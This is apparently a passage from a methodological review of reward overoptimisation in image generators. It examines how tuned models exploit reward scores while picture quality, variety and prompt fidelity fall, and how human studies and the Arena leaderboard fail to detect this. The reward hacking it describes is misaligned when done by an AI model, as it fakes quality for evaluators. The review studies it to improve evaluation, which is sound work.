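Tuning on HPS made the larger generator's pictures less realistic, which is consistent with the paper's argument, but it made the smaller generator's pictures more realistic. Perhaps the smaller generator was poor enough that brighter, cleaner pictures also looked more real. When the team added the detector, the larger generator improved on all three measures. The paper does not report which checkpoints it used for these results, which matters because the run's scores collapse after step 1,200.

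Hong and colleagues then built ArtifactReward, which uses a language model to judge whether a picture contains unrealistic faults. It chose the clean image in 161 of the 202 pairs. Adding it to HPS raised the larger generator's realism score from GPT-4o from 0.475 to 0.661, although GPT-4o and the model behind ArtifactReward could miss some of the same faults. People labelled the 202 pairs, but none rated the tuned generators' pictures. The evidence of harm during training comes from automatic scores, tracked throughout each run, and from the authors' own inspection.

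### More recent runs

Later studies with other generators and rewards found similar patterns. In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026), the training reward and PickScore rose together early on. In long runs, PickScore then stalled or fell, while the training reward levelled off or fluctuated. The generator sometimes added people not mentioned in the prompt, and it drifted towards an anime style unless the prompt specified realism.

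*AutoRubric-T2I* (Kao, Huo and colleagues, 2026) also reports unrequested people, with a different reward model, HPSv3. After 500 training steps, a prompt for a chef's hat hidden behind a snowball produced a picture with a person in it, and HPSv3 gave the picture a high score. The paper also shows images from successive stages of training, and their visual quality falls as the reward rises.

Two benchmarks gave opposite results for the same tuned generator. On TIIF, which tests how well pictures follow instructions, tuning Stable Diffusion 3.5 on HPSv3 raised the overall score from 65.3 to 68.8 for short prompts and from 62.7 to 64.3 for long ones. On UniGenBench++, which has a similar purpose, the corresponding scores fell from 61.0 to 58.8 and from 64.0 to 62.6. A paper that used only one of these benchmarks could have reported either a gain or a loss, depending on which it used. Human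 ratings might have resolved the conflict, but the human study reported alongside these scores compared only the finished generators.

*T2I-R1* (2025) also had people rate only finished generators. Eight graduate students ranked pictures from four tuned versions of a generator by visual appeal alone. Two versions were each tuned on a single reward, either an object detector or a model that answers questions about images. The students ranked these below the two tuned on combinations of rewards, even though the single-reward versions had high benchmark scores. The paper suggests that combining rewards prevents the generator from overfitting to one. But both combinations included HPS, which rewards attractive pictures, so the students may have preferred those versions because of HPS rather than because rewards were combined. The ranking also included no untuned version, so it can't show that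 any version had become worse than the original.

A tuning method can look safer than it is if it has raised the reward less than others. To avoid this, *Explore or Converge?* (2026) compares methods on other measures after training each one to an aesthetic score close to 6.0. It also follows the methods to higher scores, where its own method held up well until the score reached 7 and then deteriorated slightly. All the judges in these comparisons were automatic.

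### Where the curves part

The main studies differ in who or what detected the harm and in how much of the training they covered:

| Study | Evidence of harm | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Otani and colleagues | People | One finished model |
| Clark and colleagues | Authors' inspection, a second reward model | Several points in training |
| Kim and colleagues | People for lost quality, example images for excessive tuning | One checkpoint per generator for the ratings |
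| *T2I-R1* | People | One checkpoint per generator |
| Hong and colleagues | Other automatic scores, authors' inspection | Curves over training |
| *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* | A second reward model, authors' inspection | Trend over training |
| Kao and colleagues | Authors' inspection, one of two benchmarks | Images over training, benchmarks for tuned generators |

Together, these studies are good evidence that overoptimisation happens in image generation, because the same kinds of fault appear with different generators, rewards and teams, and many of the faults are obvious. But none of the studies had people judge the same generator throughout its training, so they provide much less evidence about when people would begin to prefer an earlier checkpoint.

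A single comparison at the end of training cannot answer that. Suppose two teams each tune a generator for 1,000 steps and the true win rates against the original are:

| Step | 250 | 500 | 750 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First run | 52% | 54% | 56% | 58% |
| Second run | 60% | 65% | 62% | 58% |

Both teams report 58% at step 1,000, and the reward may have risen throughout both runs. The first generator is still improving and might benefit from more training. The second has been getting worse since step 500, so its team should have released that checkpoint. More raters at step 1,000 would make both results more precise but would not reveal this difference.

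Having raters compare checkpoints directly would reveal the difference. If the win rates combine as they do in the Elo system, raters would choose the second run's step-500 pictures over its final ones about 57% of the time. Detecting that preference with 80% power takes about 360 independent votes, which would cost roughly £76 before fees at the rate Nagy and colleagues paid for their gesture study. Teams often have the checkpoints already. Kao and colleagues, for example, saved one every 25 steps.

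Early stopping depends on the same information, because the team has to know when to stop. If its only guide is the reward that the generator is exploiting, it may stop too late. Ba and colleagues object that early stopping halts training before the collapse without removing the cause.

### What one picture per prompt hides

The collapse that Clark and colleagues saw would be hard to detect in an ordinary human study, because raters usually see only one picture from each generator for each prompt. If a generator produces almost the same attractive cat every time, a rater who sees only one of those pictures has no reason to mark it down.

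Losing variety can even raise the win rate. Suppose raters agree on quality, and a tuned generator responds to a prompt with the same picture every time, one that is better than 80% of the original generator's pictures for that prompt. It will win 80% of single-picture comparisons. But many people generate several pictures and keep their favourite. The best of four from the original generator beats the repeated picture 59% of the time:

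1 − 0.8^4 ≈ 0.59

So someone who makes four pictures at a time would usually be better off with the generator that lost the study by 80% to 20%. The study would have correctly measured only the preference of people who take the first picture they get.

To judge variety, raters need to see several pictures made from the same prompt with different seeds. Adding prompts doesn't help, because each new prompt still contributes only one picture per generator. Kim and colleagues showed sets of four, but reported judgments of fit and quality, not variety.

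Automatic measures can help detect this kind of collapse. *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (2025) uses LPIPS, which estimates how different two images look, and reports it both across all images and among images from the same prompt. The same-prompt figure matters more here, since a generator can draw cats that look different from its horses while drawing the same cat every time. The paper's sample images from two rival methods, DDPO and DRaFT, come from the last checkpoint before significant collapse. This is fair to the rivals, but readers who don't know how the checkpoint was chosen could conclude from the images that these methods do not collapse.

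A high LPIPS score doesn't guarantee good pictures, because badly distorted pictures can also differ from each other. When Clark and colleagues added a reward for differences between images, the pictures became more varied but overly stylised, and their aesthetic scores fell.

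## What individual papers disclose

No training study had people judge the same generator throughout a run. Readers usually get one comparison at the end of training, and how much they can conclude from it depends on what else the team discloses. Five papers from 2024 to 2026 show that a team can disclose a lot and still leave an important question open. The papers were hand-picked, so they can't show how common any practice is.

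Two of the papers are about reward tuning. In *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues (2024) tuned Stable Diffusion 2 with the reward model ImageReward and used human votes to argue that rival methods overoptimise. (This is not the team that surveyed video papers.) Wang and colleagues proposed the tuning method Pref-GRPO to remedy overoptimisation.

The other three papers describe their raters more fully, though none of them tunes a generator. *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Progressive Seed Pruning* (Guimarães and Perona, 2026) uses a reward model to choose between pictures while the generator is still making them. *COMFYCLAW* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents an AI agent that builds and repairs image-generation pipelines. *KnowVis*, by Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) at the company Kling AI, tests whether generators get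 facts right, such as how a lens bends light.

| Detail | Zhang and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Guimarães and Perona | Yu and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Choose between two images | No human comparison | Does the image fit the prompt, yes or no? | Score from 1 to 5 | Score from 1 to 5 |
| Raters | Hired and trained, number not given | None (reward models and Gemini judge) | 249, recruited on Prolific | Trained, had to pass a test | 2, hired |
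| Ratings per item | 5 | None | 3 | 3 | 1, judging by the totals |
| Agreement | Not given | None | 80.3% of images unanimous | Alpha 0.72 | Not given |
| Instructions | Published, with examples | None | Published, with examples | Scoring guide published | Published |
| Prompts | 300 from DiffusionDB, 100 from PartiPrompts, at random | Three benchmarks | All 553 in GenEval | 100 of 550, covering every subject | Random samples from four benchmarks |
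| Overlap with training | Not stated for DiffusionDB | None, but the same pipeline wrote both sets | No training | Tests existing models | Agent learned from the same benchmarks |
| Checkpoint or image choice | Trained until the reward levelled off, same seed for both images | Checkpoint not stated, same starting noise | Reward model picks from several seeds | Existing models | Agent keeps its best-scoring attempt |
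| Ties or disagreements | "Similar" allowed, treatment not stated | None | Majority of three | Rules fixed before rating | Not needed for scores |
| Statistical test | Not given | None | Not given | Warns against relying on small differences | Not given |

### Human votes as evidence of overoptimisation

Zhang and colleagues trained copies of the same generator with their own method and four others, using the same 1.5 million user prompts for each. They then had people compare the pictures from their own method with those from each of the other four.

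| Method | ImageReward, DiffusionDB prompts | ImageReward, PartiPrompts | Rank by human preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReFL | 1.290 | 0.832 | 4 |
| Zhang and colleagues' method | 0.845 | 0.731 | 1 |
| DRaFT | 0.818 | 0.632 | 3 |
| Reward-weighted training | 0.438 | 0.624 | 2 |
| RAFT | 0.338 | 0.504 | 5 |
| Original generator | 0.170 | 0.414 | not ranked |

Like DRaFT, ReFL calculates directly which changes to the generator would raise the reward. It had by far the highest ImageReward score, but people ranked it fourth of five. Its pictures were crowded with fine detail and noise. Reward-weighted training uses the original generator's pictures and gives more weight to high-scoring ones. It had the second-highest ImageReward score, about a third of ReFL's on DiffusionDB prompts.

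The team based its instructions on the guidelines that ImageReward's raters had followed, so the people who disliked ReFL's pictures had learned much the same definition of a good picture as the people whose choices trained the reward model. This makes the result more convincing, because different criteria are unlikely to explain why the raters' judgments differed from the reward model's scores.

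The same overlap makes the paper's main result harder to generalise. Raters preferred the tuned generator to the original 80.3% of the time, but they had been instructed that fidelity and beauty usually matter more than fit to the prompt. People without those instructions might weigh these qualities differently.

Chance cannot plausibly explain the 80.3%. Even if the figure covers only the 300 DiffusionDB prompts, and the five votes on each pair always agreed and so count as one, the 95% interval would run from about 76% to 85%. The missing agreement figure and significance test matter more for the ranking of rivals with similar results.

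The choice of checkpoint matters more for the argument about overoptimisation. The team trained each method until its reward stopped rising, except RAFT, which became unstable. Like Kim and colleagues' rule, this stopping rule can select a checkpoint from after quality has peaked, and it puts the method that exploits the reward fastest at the greatest disadvantage. An earlier ReFL or DRaFT checkpoint might have done much better with raters.

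As a safeguard, Zhang and colleagues' method also trains on ordinary captioned images. Without them, its pictures became grainier and less realistic. DRaFT was the only rival method that did not have such images.

The human votes are therefore good evidence that ReFL's final checkpoint was worse than its reward suggested. They can't show that ReFL had become worse than the original generator, because the team reports only comparisons that include its own generator.

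Readers also can't tell how many of the test prompts the generators had trained on. The team set aside 2,000 DiffusionDB prompts for testing but does not say whether the 300 in the human study came from them. If the team drew the 300 from the whole collection of 1.5 million, the generators would have trained on nearly all of them. Raters also preferred the team's generator on the 100 PartiPrompts, which come from a separate source, so the ranking does not depend on whether the 300 were training prompts.

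Tuning on ImageReward made the skin tones of people in the pictures less varied, a drawback that these comparisons would not have shown. The team's measure of imbalance, which is 0 when four skin-tone categories are equally common, rose from 0.567 to 0.659. A rater who sees one picture per prompt can't notice this change. In a separate study, the team showed raters two sets of six pictures made from the same prompt and asked which set had more varied skin tones. This is a sensible way to test variety, but the team used it for a generator tuned to increase skin-tone diversity, not for the one tuned on ImageReward.

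### A preference method without human preferences

Pref-GRPO changes how training uses the reward. Wang and colleagues point out that the usual practice of dividing by the group's standard deviation can turn tiny score differences into strong training signals. For example, scores of 0.281, 0.280 and 0.279 produce the same advantages as 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1.

Their method has a model compare every pair of pictures in a group of eight, and uses each picture's win rate as its reward:

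reward = comparisons won / (group size − 1)

In a useful check, the team kept the reward model UnifiedReward and only converted its scores to win rates. The pictures darkened much less than before. It isn't obvious that win rates should solve the problem, since they also ignore how close two pictures are.

Despite the method's name, the paper includes no human comparison of its pictures with anyone else's. Gemini 2.5 Pro judges whether they follow the prompt, and four automatic models judge their quality. Three of those four played no part in training, and the team treats them as independent:

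| Tuned with | ImageReward | PickScore | Aesthetic score | What the team saw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original generator) | 1.27 | 22.42 | 6.13 | |
| HPSv2 | 1.34 | 22.62 | 6.20 | Over-saturated colours |
| UnifiedReward | 1.38 | 22.88 | 6.31 | Unnaturally dark pictures |
| Pref-GRPO | 1.44 | 23.02 | 6.52 | Neither fault |

All three independent models scored the two generators that the team considers clear cases of reward hacking higher than the original generator. The models evidently do not penalise these faults much, so their even higher scores for Pref-GRPO are weak evidence that it avoided them. The team's own inspection and example images are better evidence.

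The team saw picture quality collapse at around step 160 of the HPSv2 run, but does not say which checkpoints produced the scores in the table. The scores might come from checkpoints before the worst damage.

For the paper, five people checked 400 individual requirements, such as whether an object had the right colour, and Gemini matched their majority answer 83% of the time (Cohen's kappa 0.66). This supports using Gemini to score how well pictures follow prompts, but it doesn't show whether people like the pictures.

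The team also flipped 10% of the comparison model's choices at random to imitate human disagreement, and the method still did well. Real raters probably disagree more than this. Two people who each depart from a shared judgement 10% of the time would agree on 82% of pairs. If each image is equally likely to win, that is an alpha of about 0.64, well above the averages that Wiles and colleagues found for side-by-side votes.

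A small human study would have been cheap next to the training, which used 64 specialised processors.

### How much choosing the picture can do

Guimarães and Perona's method starts making eight pictures from eight seeds. A quarter of the way through, ImageReward scores the unfinished pictures and the method drops the four with the lowest scores. It drops two more halfway through and keeps the better of the last two at the end. The whole process takes about as many generation steps as making four complete pictures.

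The human study is unusually well described. All 249 raters had experience evaluating AI output, and each judged about 100 images. The answer buttons stayed hidden for a short time after each image loaded, so raters could not click straight through. The team did not test how much this delay changed the answers.

Raters said these shares of the pictures fitted their prompts:

| Generator | One picture | Best of four, chosen by ImageReward | Seed pruning |
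|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 43.1% | 59.4% | 62.4% |
| SDXL | 53.1% | 68.2% | 71.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 78.7% | 83.1% | 84.1% |

Choosing the best of four pictures raised the share by about 16 points for Stable Diffusion 1.5, without any change to the generator. Papers therefore need to report how their images were chosen. If a team used a reward model to pick from four pictures by its tuned generator but took the first picture from the original generator, it could report a large gain even if tuning had no effect.

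Guimarães and Perona also tested generators tuned with Diffusion-DPO, which learns directly from people's choices between pairs of pictures. They scored the pictures automatically with GenEval, which uses an object detector to check whether a picture contains what the prompt asked for. Diffusion-DPO raised SDXL's score from 0.529 to 0.581, while choosing the best of four pictures from untuned SDXL raised it to 0.629. The human study did not include the tuned versions, so it can't show whether people would see the same difference.

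The team concludes that its method scored highest with raters on all three generators. Its advantage over a single picture is large on the two older generators, but its advantage over other ways of choosing pictures is much less certain. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, it led the runner-up, another search method, by 0.4 points, or about two images out of 553. Its 3-point leads over best-of-four on the older generators would be statistically significant only if the two methods' verdicts differed on fewer than about 13% of the prompts. The paper reports neither that share nor a significance test.

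The team describes each published score as the average of yes-or-no decisions on 553 images, but seven of the 15 scores do not match any whole number of images out of 553. Either averaging by category, as GenEval does, or a few missing images would explain this.

A more important omission is the raters' answers to a second question, asked about every image, on whether it was well made. The team asked it only to discourage people from marking down ugly pictures on the first question, and published none of the 24,885 answers. These could help test Guimarães and Perona's argument that their method is less prone to reward hacking than its rivals. For example, they might show whether choosing pictures by ImageReward favours attractive fit over sound anatomy.

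The study also nearly repeats an earlier one. The team used the questions and instructions from GenEval 2's human study, but with its own pictures and interface. The earlier study found that 56.6% of SDXL's pictures and 77.0% of Stable Diffusion 3.5's fitted their prompts, while this one found 53.1% and 78.7%. The two studies ranked the generators in the same order, and chance could explain the differences between their percentages.

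### Comparing 80.3% with 0.72

Guimarães and Perona report 80.3% agreement among raters, and Yu and colleagues report an alpha of 0.72. The two numbers measure different things, so the first is not necessarily the better result. The 80.3% is the share of images on which all the raters gave the same answer, with no correction for chance.

The paper contains enough information to estimate alpha. On the 19.7% of images without unanimous answers, two raters disagreed with the third, so two of the three possible pairs of raters disagreed. Across all images, the observed disagreement between pairs is therefore:

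0.197 × 2/3 ≈ 0.131

About two thirds of the answers were "yes", so chance would produce disagreement of about 2 × 0.67 × 0.33, or 0.44. This gives:

alpha ≈ 1 − 0.131 / 0.44 ≈ 0.70

Alpha could be from about 0.66 to 0.72, depending on the exact share of "yes" answers. The two studies probably had similar agreement by this measure.

Yu and colleagues report both kinds of figure for two sets of ratings, which makes the comparison clearer:

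| Ratings | Raters per item | Possible answers | Unanimous | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed pruning: fit to prompt | 3 | 2 | 80.3% | about 0.70 (estimated) |
| KnowVis: factual checks | 5 | 2 | 82.6% | 0.77 |
| KnowVis: quality, beauty and satisfaction | 3 | 5 | 57.0% | 0.72 |

Unanimity is harder to reach with five raters than with three, and harder with five possible scores than with a yes or no. Only 57% of the KnowVis scores were unanimous, but in another 30% of cases the highest and lowest scores were one point apart. Alpha can give these disagreements less weight than larger ones, while a count of unanimous answers doesn't distinguish between them.

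The three KnowVis raters, whose alpha was 0.72, did not see each other's scores, but their screen showed the evidence that an AI judge had produced about the same picture. They may have agreed on overall satisfaction partly because they had read the same list of factual errors. They had also trained together on borderline cases. Their agreement shows that they applied a shared standard consistently, but untrained viewers might agree much less.

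The team handled disagreements carefully. It calculated alpha from the original scores, since calculating it after review would have overstated agreement. It also decided in advance to average scores at most one point apart without review and to review any further apart, which happened in 12.8% of cases. A team that writes such rules after seeing the scores can choose, even unintentionally, the ones that suit its favoured model.

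*KnowVis* compares existing generators, including one of Kling AI's own, so the company had an interest in the outcome. Its model was nevertheless among the weaker ones on the main factual test, which an AI judge scored.

### Published instructions, one rating per picture

Li and colleagues disclose several details that papers often omit. They publish the instructions for raters and report that they shuffled the images, hid which method had made each one, and paid 10 cents per image. They do not directly state how many ratings each image received, but they paid $240 for 2,400 annotations of 2,400 images, so apparently only one of the two raters judged each image.

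Each image received only one rating, so nobody can calculate how well the two raters agreed. If they split the work evenly, each rater's taste determined half of the result. The instructions also asked them to combine fit to the prompt, beauty and technical quality into one score, so readers can't tell which of these improved.

The published averages cover only one of the three language models that the team used to run its agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5. With 50 images in each group, that accounts for 800 of the 2,400 ratings:

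| Image generator | Benchmark | Baseline | With the agent's full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Image | Average of four | 3.65 | 4.49 |
| Z-Image-Turbo | GenEval 2 | 3.58 | 4.36 |
| Z-Image-Turbo | DPG-Bench | 4.54 | 4.60 |
| Z-Image-Turbo | OneIG, English | 4.42 | 4.59 |
| Z-Image-Turbo | OneIG, Chinese | 4.48 | 4.55 |

The gain for LongCat-Image is large. For Z-Image-Turbo, nearly three quarters of the average gain comes from one benchmark. The paper gives no standard deviations, but if they were about 0.8 in each group, a gap between two groups of 50 would need to exceed roughly 0.3 points to be significant, and the other three gaps are smaller than that.

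Even the large gains have more than one possible cause. The team credits them to "skills", written procedures that the agent works out from its earlier successes and failures. But the agent learned these skills on the same four benchmarks that supplied the rated pictures, and the team does not say whether any rated prompt also contributed to a skill.

The baseline also differed from the full system in more than its skills. It made only one picture, while the full system had an AI model check each picture, tried again when something was wrong, and kept the attempt with the highest score. The seed-pruning study found that choosing the best of four pictures can produce a large gain by itself. Measuring what the skills add would have required showing raters pictures from a version with the same checks and the same number of attempts, but no new skills.

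## A public voting site as the test

In most of the studies so far, the researchers chose the prompts and told the raters what to judge. On a public voting site, or arena, visitors usually ask for whatever pictures they want and judge them by their own standards, so a developer can't pick favourable prompts. Each generator usually receives thousands of votes. Arena, formerly LMArena, is one of the largest such sites. As of 29 November 2026, its Art category alone had 953,510 votes on 88 image generators.

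### From votes to ratings

A visitor to Arena types a prompt and sees two pictures from two unnamed generators. The visitor votes for one, and only then learns which generators made them. Arena's published policy is to collect at least 1,000 votes on a model before listing it (Arena, 2026).

The site turns the votes into ratings with a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each generator the number that best fits all the votes when the generators are rated together. Only differences between ratings have a meaning. The ratings use the same scale as the Elo ratings in the gesture study, and the same formula converts a lead into an expected win rate. A lead of 10 points means winning about 51% of the time, 50 points about 57%, 100 points 64% and 200 points 76%.

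This method can compare two generators that were never paired in a vote, by using their results against the same other generators. But it gives each generator a single rating, even though a generator can be good at some subjects and poor at others. According to Arena, Qwen-Image-2512 ranked 13th overall but sixth for portraits in January 2026. The overall rating therefore depends on what visitors ask for, and about 43% of their prompts are for photorealistic or cinematic pictures.

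### Tuning a generator on Arena's votes

Arena's researchers ran the most informative test of reward tuning on an arena. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on about 5 million Arena votes, after removing careless voters and poor prompts. They used it to tune two open-weight generators, FLUX.2-dev and Ideogram-4, and then entered the tuned versions on the site.

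They first tried tuning FLUX.2-dev on the reward model alone. The reward kept rising, while quality, as judged by the language model Gemini 3.5 Flash, soon levelled off and then fell. The team saved five checkpoints from each run and had Gemini compare each one's pictures with the original generator's on 1,000 prompts. The best checkpoint won only 50.7% of the time, and 41.7% when another language model, GPT-5.4, was the judge. The pictures stayed attractive but left out more and more of what the prompt asked for. On Ideogram-4, the best checkpoint from the same kind of run won only 26.6% of the time.

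The team therefore added written checks. For each of 10,000 training prompts, a language model wrote an average of about 18 yes-or-no questions to check whether the picture matched the prompt. A second list checked for unwanted content. It counted only for prompts that left little room for invention, because a prompt like "cat in red moccasins" leaves the generator free to add a background. The checks did not work alone either. A generator tuned only on the first list won 36.6% of comparisons, and its pictures lost detail and style. Combining both lists with the reward model raised the win rate to 64.2%.

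Ban and colleagues then examined 205 failures of that generator and found two recurring faults. It added unrequested, garbled text, and it tended to produce photographs when the prompt asked for another style, such as a storybook illustration. They trained a second version with a detector for each fault. When a detector found a fault, it cancelled any positive preference reward for that picture, but the generator got no reward for avoiding the fault. When the team instead rewarded the generator for pictures that passed the detectors, the win rate was 52.6%, compared with 63.5% for cancellation.

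The detectors did not raise the overall win rate, but the two versions failed on different prompts, so the team averaged the changes that training had made to each. The averaged version had a win rate of 66.0%. The team saw no clear reward hacking in Ideogram-4, so they put it through only the first stage, with an extra reward for legible text.

The audit is useful because it names the faults that tuning introduced, so readers can look for them. The paper does not report how many of the 205 failures showed each fault, or how common the faults were after the team added the detectors.

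### How clear the two gains are

The paper gives each Arena rating with a margin but does not define the margin. CodeSOTA's *Arena · Text-to-Image*, an independent page about the leaderboard, describes the margins there as 95% intervals. The vote counts support this. In a February 2026 copy of the leaderboard, OpenEnvision Lab's *Multimodal Arena* (2026), the model GLM Image has a margin of 9 points from 4,680 votes. With that many independent votes and evenly matched opponents, a 95% interval would be about ±10 points, while a standard error would be about 5.

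If the study's margins are of the same kind, the margin of a difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared margins. For FLUX.2-dev:

√(14² + 13²) ≈ 19

| Generator | Original | Tuned | Gain (95% interval) | Expected win rate over the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev | 1132.8 ± 14 | 1202 ± 13 | 69 (50 to 88) | 60% (57% to 62%) |
| Ideogram-4 | 1204 ± 4 | 1224 ± 13 | 20 (6 to 33) | 53% (51% to 55%) |

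Chance can't plausibly explain the gain for FLUX.2-dev. The interval for Ideogram-4's gain also excludes zero, but the gain could be as small as one extra win per hundred comparisons. If the margins were in fact standard errors, the FLUX.2-dev gain would still be clear, but the Ideogram-4 gain would not be significant.

The paper doesn't report how many votes were cast or how many people voted, but margins of error of 13 or 14 points suggest roughly 2,500 votes on each of the team's own entries. Arena votes are more informative than the same number in a typical study, because nearly every vote comes with a new prompt. But some visitors may have voted many times, which would widen the intervals.

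The 60% is also an estimate from ratings rather than a count of direct wins. Arena's policy requires at least one model in every comparison to be publicly available. If the site treated both the tuned generator and the team's copy of the original as private entries, it never compared the two directly.

The Ideogram result is weaker still because the team compared its tuned version of Ideogram-4 with the model's public entry on the site. Any differences in how the two were run could have added to the gain or hidden part of it. For FLUX.2-dev, the team ran both the original and tuned versions with the same settings, so the difference should come from tuning.

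Such differences could account for most or all of the 20 points. In OpenEnvision Lab's February copy of the ratings, the public entry for FLUX.2-dev was rated 1150, 17 points above the team's own copy of the model in the study. The ratings come from different months, but HunyuanImage 3.0 had 1151 in both tables, so the scale had probably not moved much. On another voting site, Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard*, HunyuanImage 3.0 has two entries, and the one run on Tencent's cloud service scores 985 while the other scores 944.

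### Choosing the checkpoint before the vote

The win rates from Gemini may partly reflect luck. For each run, the team reported the best of five checkpoints, using Gemini's verdicts on the same 1,000 prompts both to choose the checkpoint and to score it. The human votes do not have this selection problem.

The effect is probably small here. With this many prompts, picking the highest-scoring of five equally good checkpoints adds about 1.4 points to the win rate on average, and less if the checkpoints tend to do well on the same prompts. Bias in the Gemini judge may be a bigger problem. Models from the Gemini family wrote the questions used in training, so the judge may favour pictures that satisfy them.

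Arena's visitors voted later, on new prompts and new pictures, so if a checkpoint scored well with Gemini by luck, there is no reason to expect the same luck in the votes. Using Gemini to choose may have led the team to a better checkpoint, but the votes still measure how good that checkpoint is. They would be inflated only if the team had used the votes themselves to choose what to report.

The three kinds of judge can be compared directly, assuming that the entries on the site were the versions tuned with the Arena reward model:

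| Tuned generator | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 | Visitors (from ratings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev, first stage | 64.2% | 56.1% | 58% |
| FLUX.2-dev, averaged version | 66.0% | 57.2% | 60% |
| Ideogram-4, first stage | 55.3% | 62.3% | 53% |

All three judges favour the tuned generators, but the two language models differ on which generator gained more. A paper that reported only GPT-5.4's verdicts would have shown the larger gain for Ideogram-4. The human visitors' votes match Gemini's verdict on which gained more, although Gemini's win rates are higher in every row.

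Nobody voted on the other checkpoints, so the evidence about when quality peaks still comes from automatic judges, as it did for earlier training runs. The votes also don't establish that the later stages helped FLUX.2-dev. The averaged version rated 12 points above the first-stage version (1202.1 against 1190.3), which is less than the likely margin of error on that difference.

### The same visitors at both ends

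The final evaluation used new votes, but they came from the same site as the votes used to train the reward model. The training prompts also came from Arena's visitors. If these visitors favour pictures that look glossy at a glance, tuning could exploit that habit, and the tuned model would still score higher in the new votes.

The written checks make this less likely, because they reward pictures for following the prompt rather than for pleasing visitors. The paper doesn't report entering the generator tuned on votes alone in Arena, which would have been a more direct test. Gemini rated that generator no better than the original overall and worse at following prompts. If visitors had agreed with Gemini, that would be good evidence that Arena's votes can expose overoptimisation. If they had preferred the tuned generator, their votes would have rewarded the fault the team was trying to remove.

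Results from Artificial Analysis give some reason to doubt that a rating gap will carry over to other people. The site also ranks generators by blind votes, but its voters do not write the prompts. In September 2026 it put Ideogram 4.0 (Quality) 11 points above FLUX.2-dev, an expected win rate of about 52%. In the study's table, the original Ideogram-4 is 71 points above the original FLUX.2-dev, an expected win rate of 60%. The gap is still 54 points if the public FLUX entry from February is used instead. The difference between the two sites' gaps is nearly as large as the gain from tuning, and must come from the prompts, the voters or the way the sites run the models.

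Ban and colleagues acknowledge that they trained with only one random seed. The narrow margins therefore show only how precisely visitors rated one tuned generator. Another run of the same recipe might produce a better or worse generator, and collecting more votes on the first would not show how much the two differ.

The paper reports Arena ratings for three tuned generators but not whether the team entered others. If the team had entered five equally good variants and reported only the best, luck would have raised the reported rating by about 8 points on average, or about 10 with ten variants. That would hardly affect a gain of 69 points but would be about half of a gain of 20. All six authors work for Arena, so they had unusually easy access to the site, and the company benefits if its votes prove valuable for training. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* lists no tuned version up to 26 October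 2026, so readers can't check the ratings against a public entry.

### Private testing and the operators' reply

The best-known criticism of Arena in general also concerns the private testing of several variants. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a study of Arena's leaderboard for language models, found that a few companies had tested many versions before release and could withhold the scores they did not like. The study counted 27 private versions from Meta before the release of Llama 4.

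Arena replied that its rules for private testing had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could enter several versions if capacity allowed. It also estimated that choosing the luckiest version adds about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that this effect shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive. That estimate is plausible, since a simple calculation gives the highest-scoring of 50 equally good versions an advantage of about 14 points with 3,000 votes each. The advantage would be about 25 points with only 1,000 votes each, the site's minimum.

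Arena now marks the score of a privately tested model as preliminary until the model has received enough votes after its release. This works well against lucky scores, but only for models that their developers release. It also doesn't correct the score of a model built to please the site's visitors, since such a model will keep winning new votes.

For example, in 2025 the version of Llama 4 that did so well on the leaderboard was not the one Meta released. Simon Willison (2025), a software developer, quotes Arena's statement that Meta should have made clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena added the released version and now requires developers who want an early listing to confirm in writing that the entry is identical to the model they will release.

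These cases involve language models. No one is known to have counted private versions of image generators, but the practice exists there too. According to Microsoft's page for FLUX1.1 pro, its developer tested the model on Artificial Analysis under the codename "blueberry". Developers also have a commercial reason to rank well. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026) leads with the model's rank and a gain of 79 points over its predecessor, which corresponds to a win rate of about 61% against it.

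### Who gets the votes, and who casts them

*The Leaderboard Illusion* also objected that large companies receive much more of Arena's data than others, with an estimated 20.4% going to OpenAI and 19.2% to Google. It found that training on such data could raise a language model's score on a related test, ArenaHard, by up to 112%. Arena answered that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions with an automatic judge, so the result is weak evidence about human votes on the live site.

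In the image study, a team that trained on Arena's data gained 69 points in Arena's human voting, but the study does not show how much of that gain came from training on the votes. Ban and colleagues repeated their training with PickScore, a public reward model trained on other people's choices, in place of their own reward model. The version tuned with Arena's votes had the higher win rate when Gemini judged (66.0% versus 62.6%), but the PickScore version had the higher win rate when GPT-5.4 judged (62.3% versus 57.2%). Both versions were trained on Arena's prompts, which may have helped as much as the votes. The number of votes also mattered less than one might expect. In first-stage runs judged by Gemini, a generator tuned with a reward model trained on about 100,000 votes won 60.7%, and using the full set, more than 50 times as many, raised this to 64.2%.

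Another criticism is that blind voting may not be blind. Naseh, Peng and colleagues (2026) found in *Identifying Models Behind Text-to-Image Leaderboards* that image generators have such recognisable styles that someone could usually work out which one made a picture and vote for a favourite. They did not show that anyone had done this on a real leaderboard. Arena removes votes from people with statistically unusual voting patterns, which should catch crude attempts, but someone who votes mostly like everyone else would be harder to spot.

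Ordinary visitors also add noise. Some ask the image generators for a résumé or a video, or type random text. When Arena removed about 15% of image prompts for reasons like these, the ratings of strong generators rose and those of weak ones fell, because votes on meaningless prompts had narrowed the gap between them. The filtered ratings are less noisy, but the gap between two generators can change when the site changes its filter, even if the generators stay the same.

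The mix of voters can change too. In April 2026, Arena announced that GPT-Image-2 had entered the leaderboard with a score of 1512. This was 242 points ahead of its nearest rivals, which would mean winning about 80% of comparisons with them. Two weeks later, Arena updated the score to reflect what it called its "full user base". The changelog does not include the new score or any description of who had voted before.

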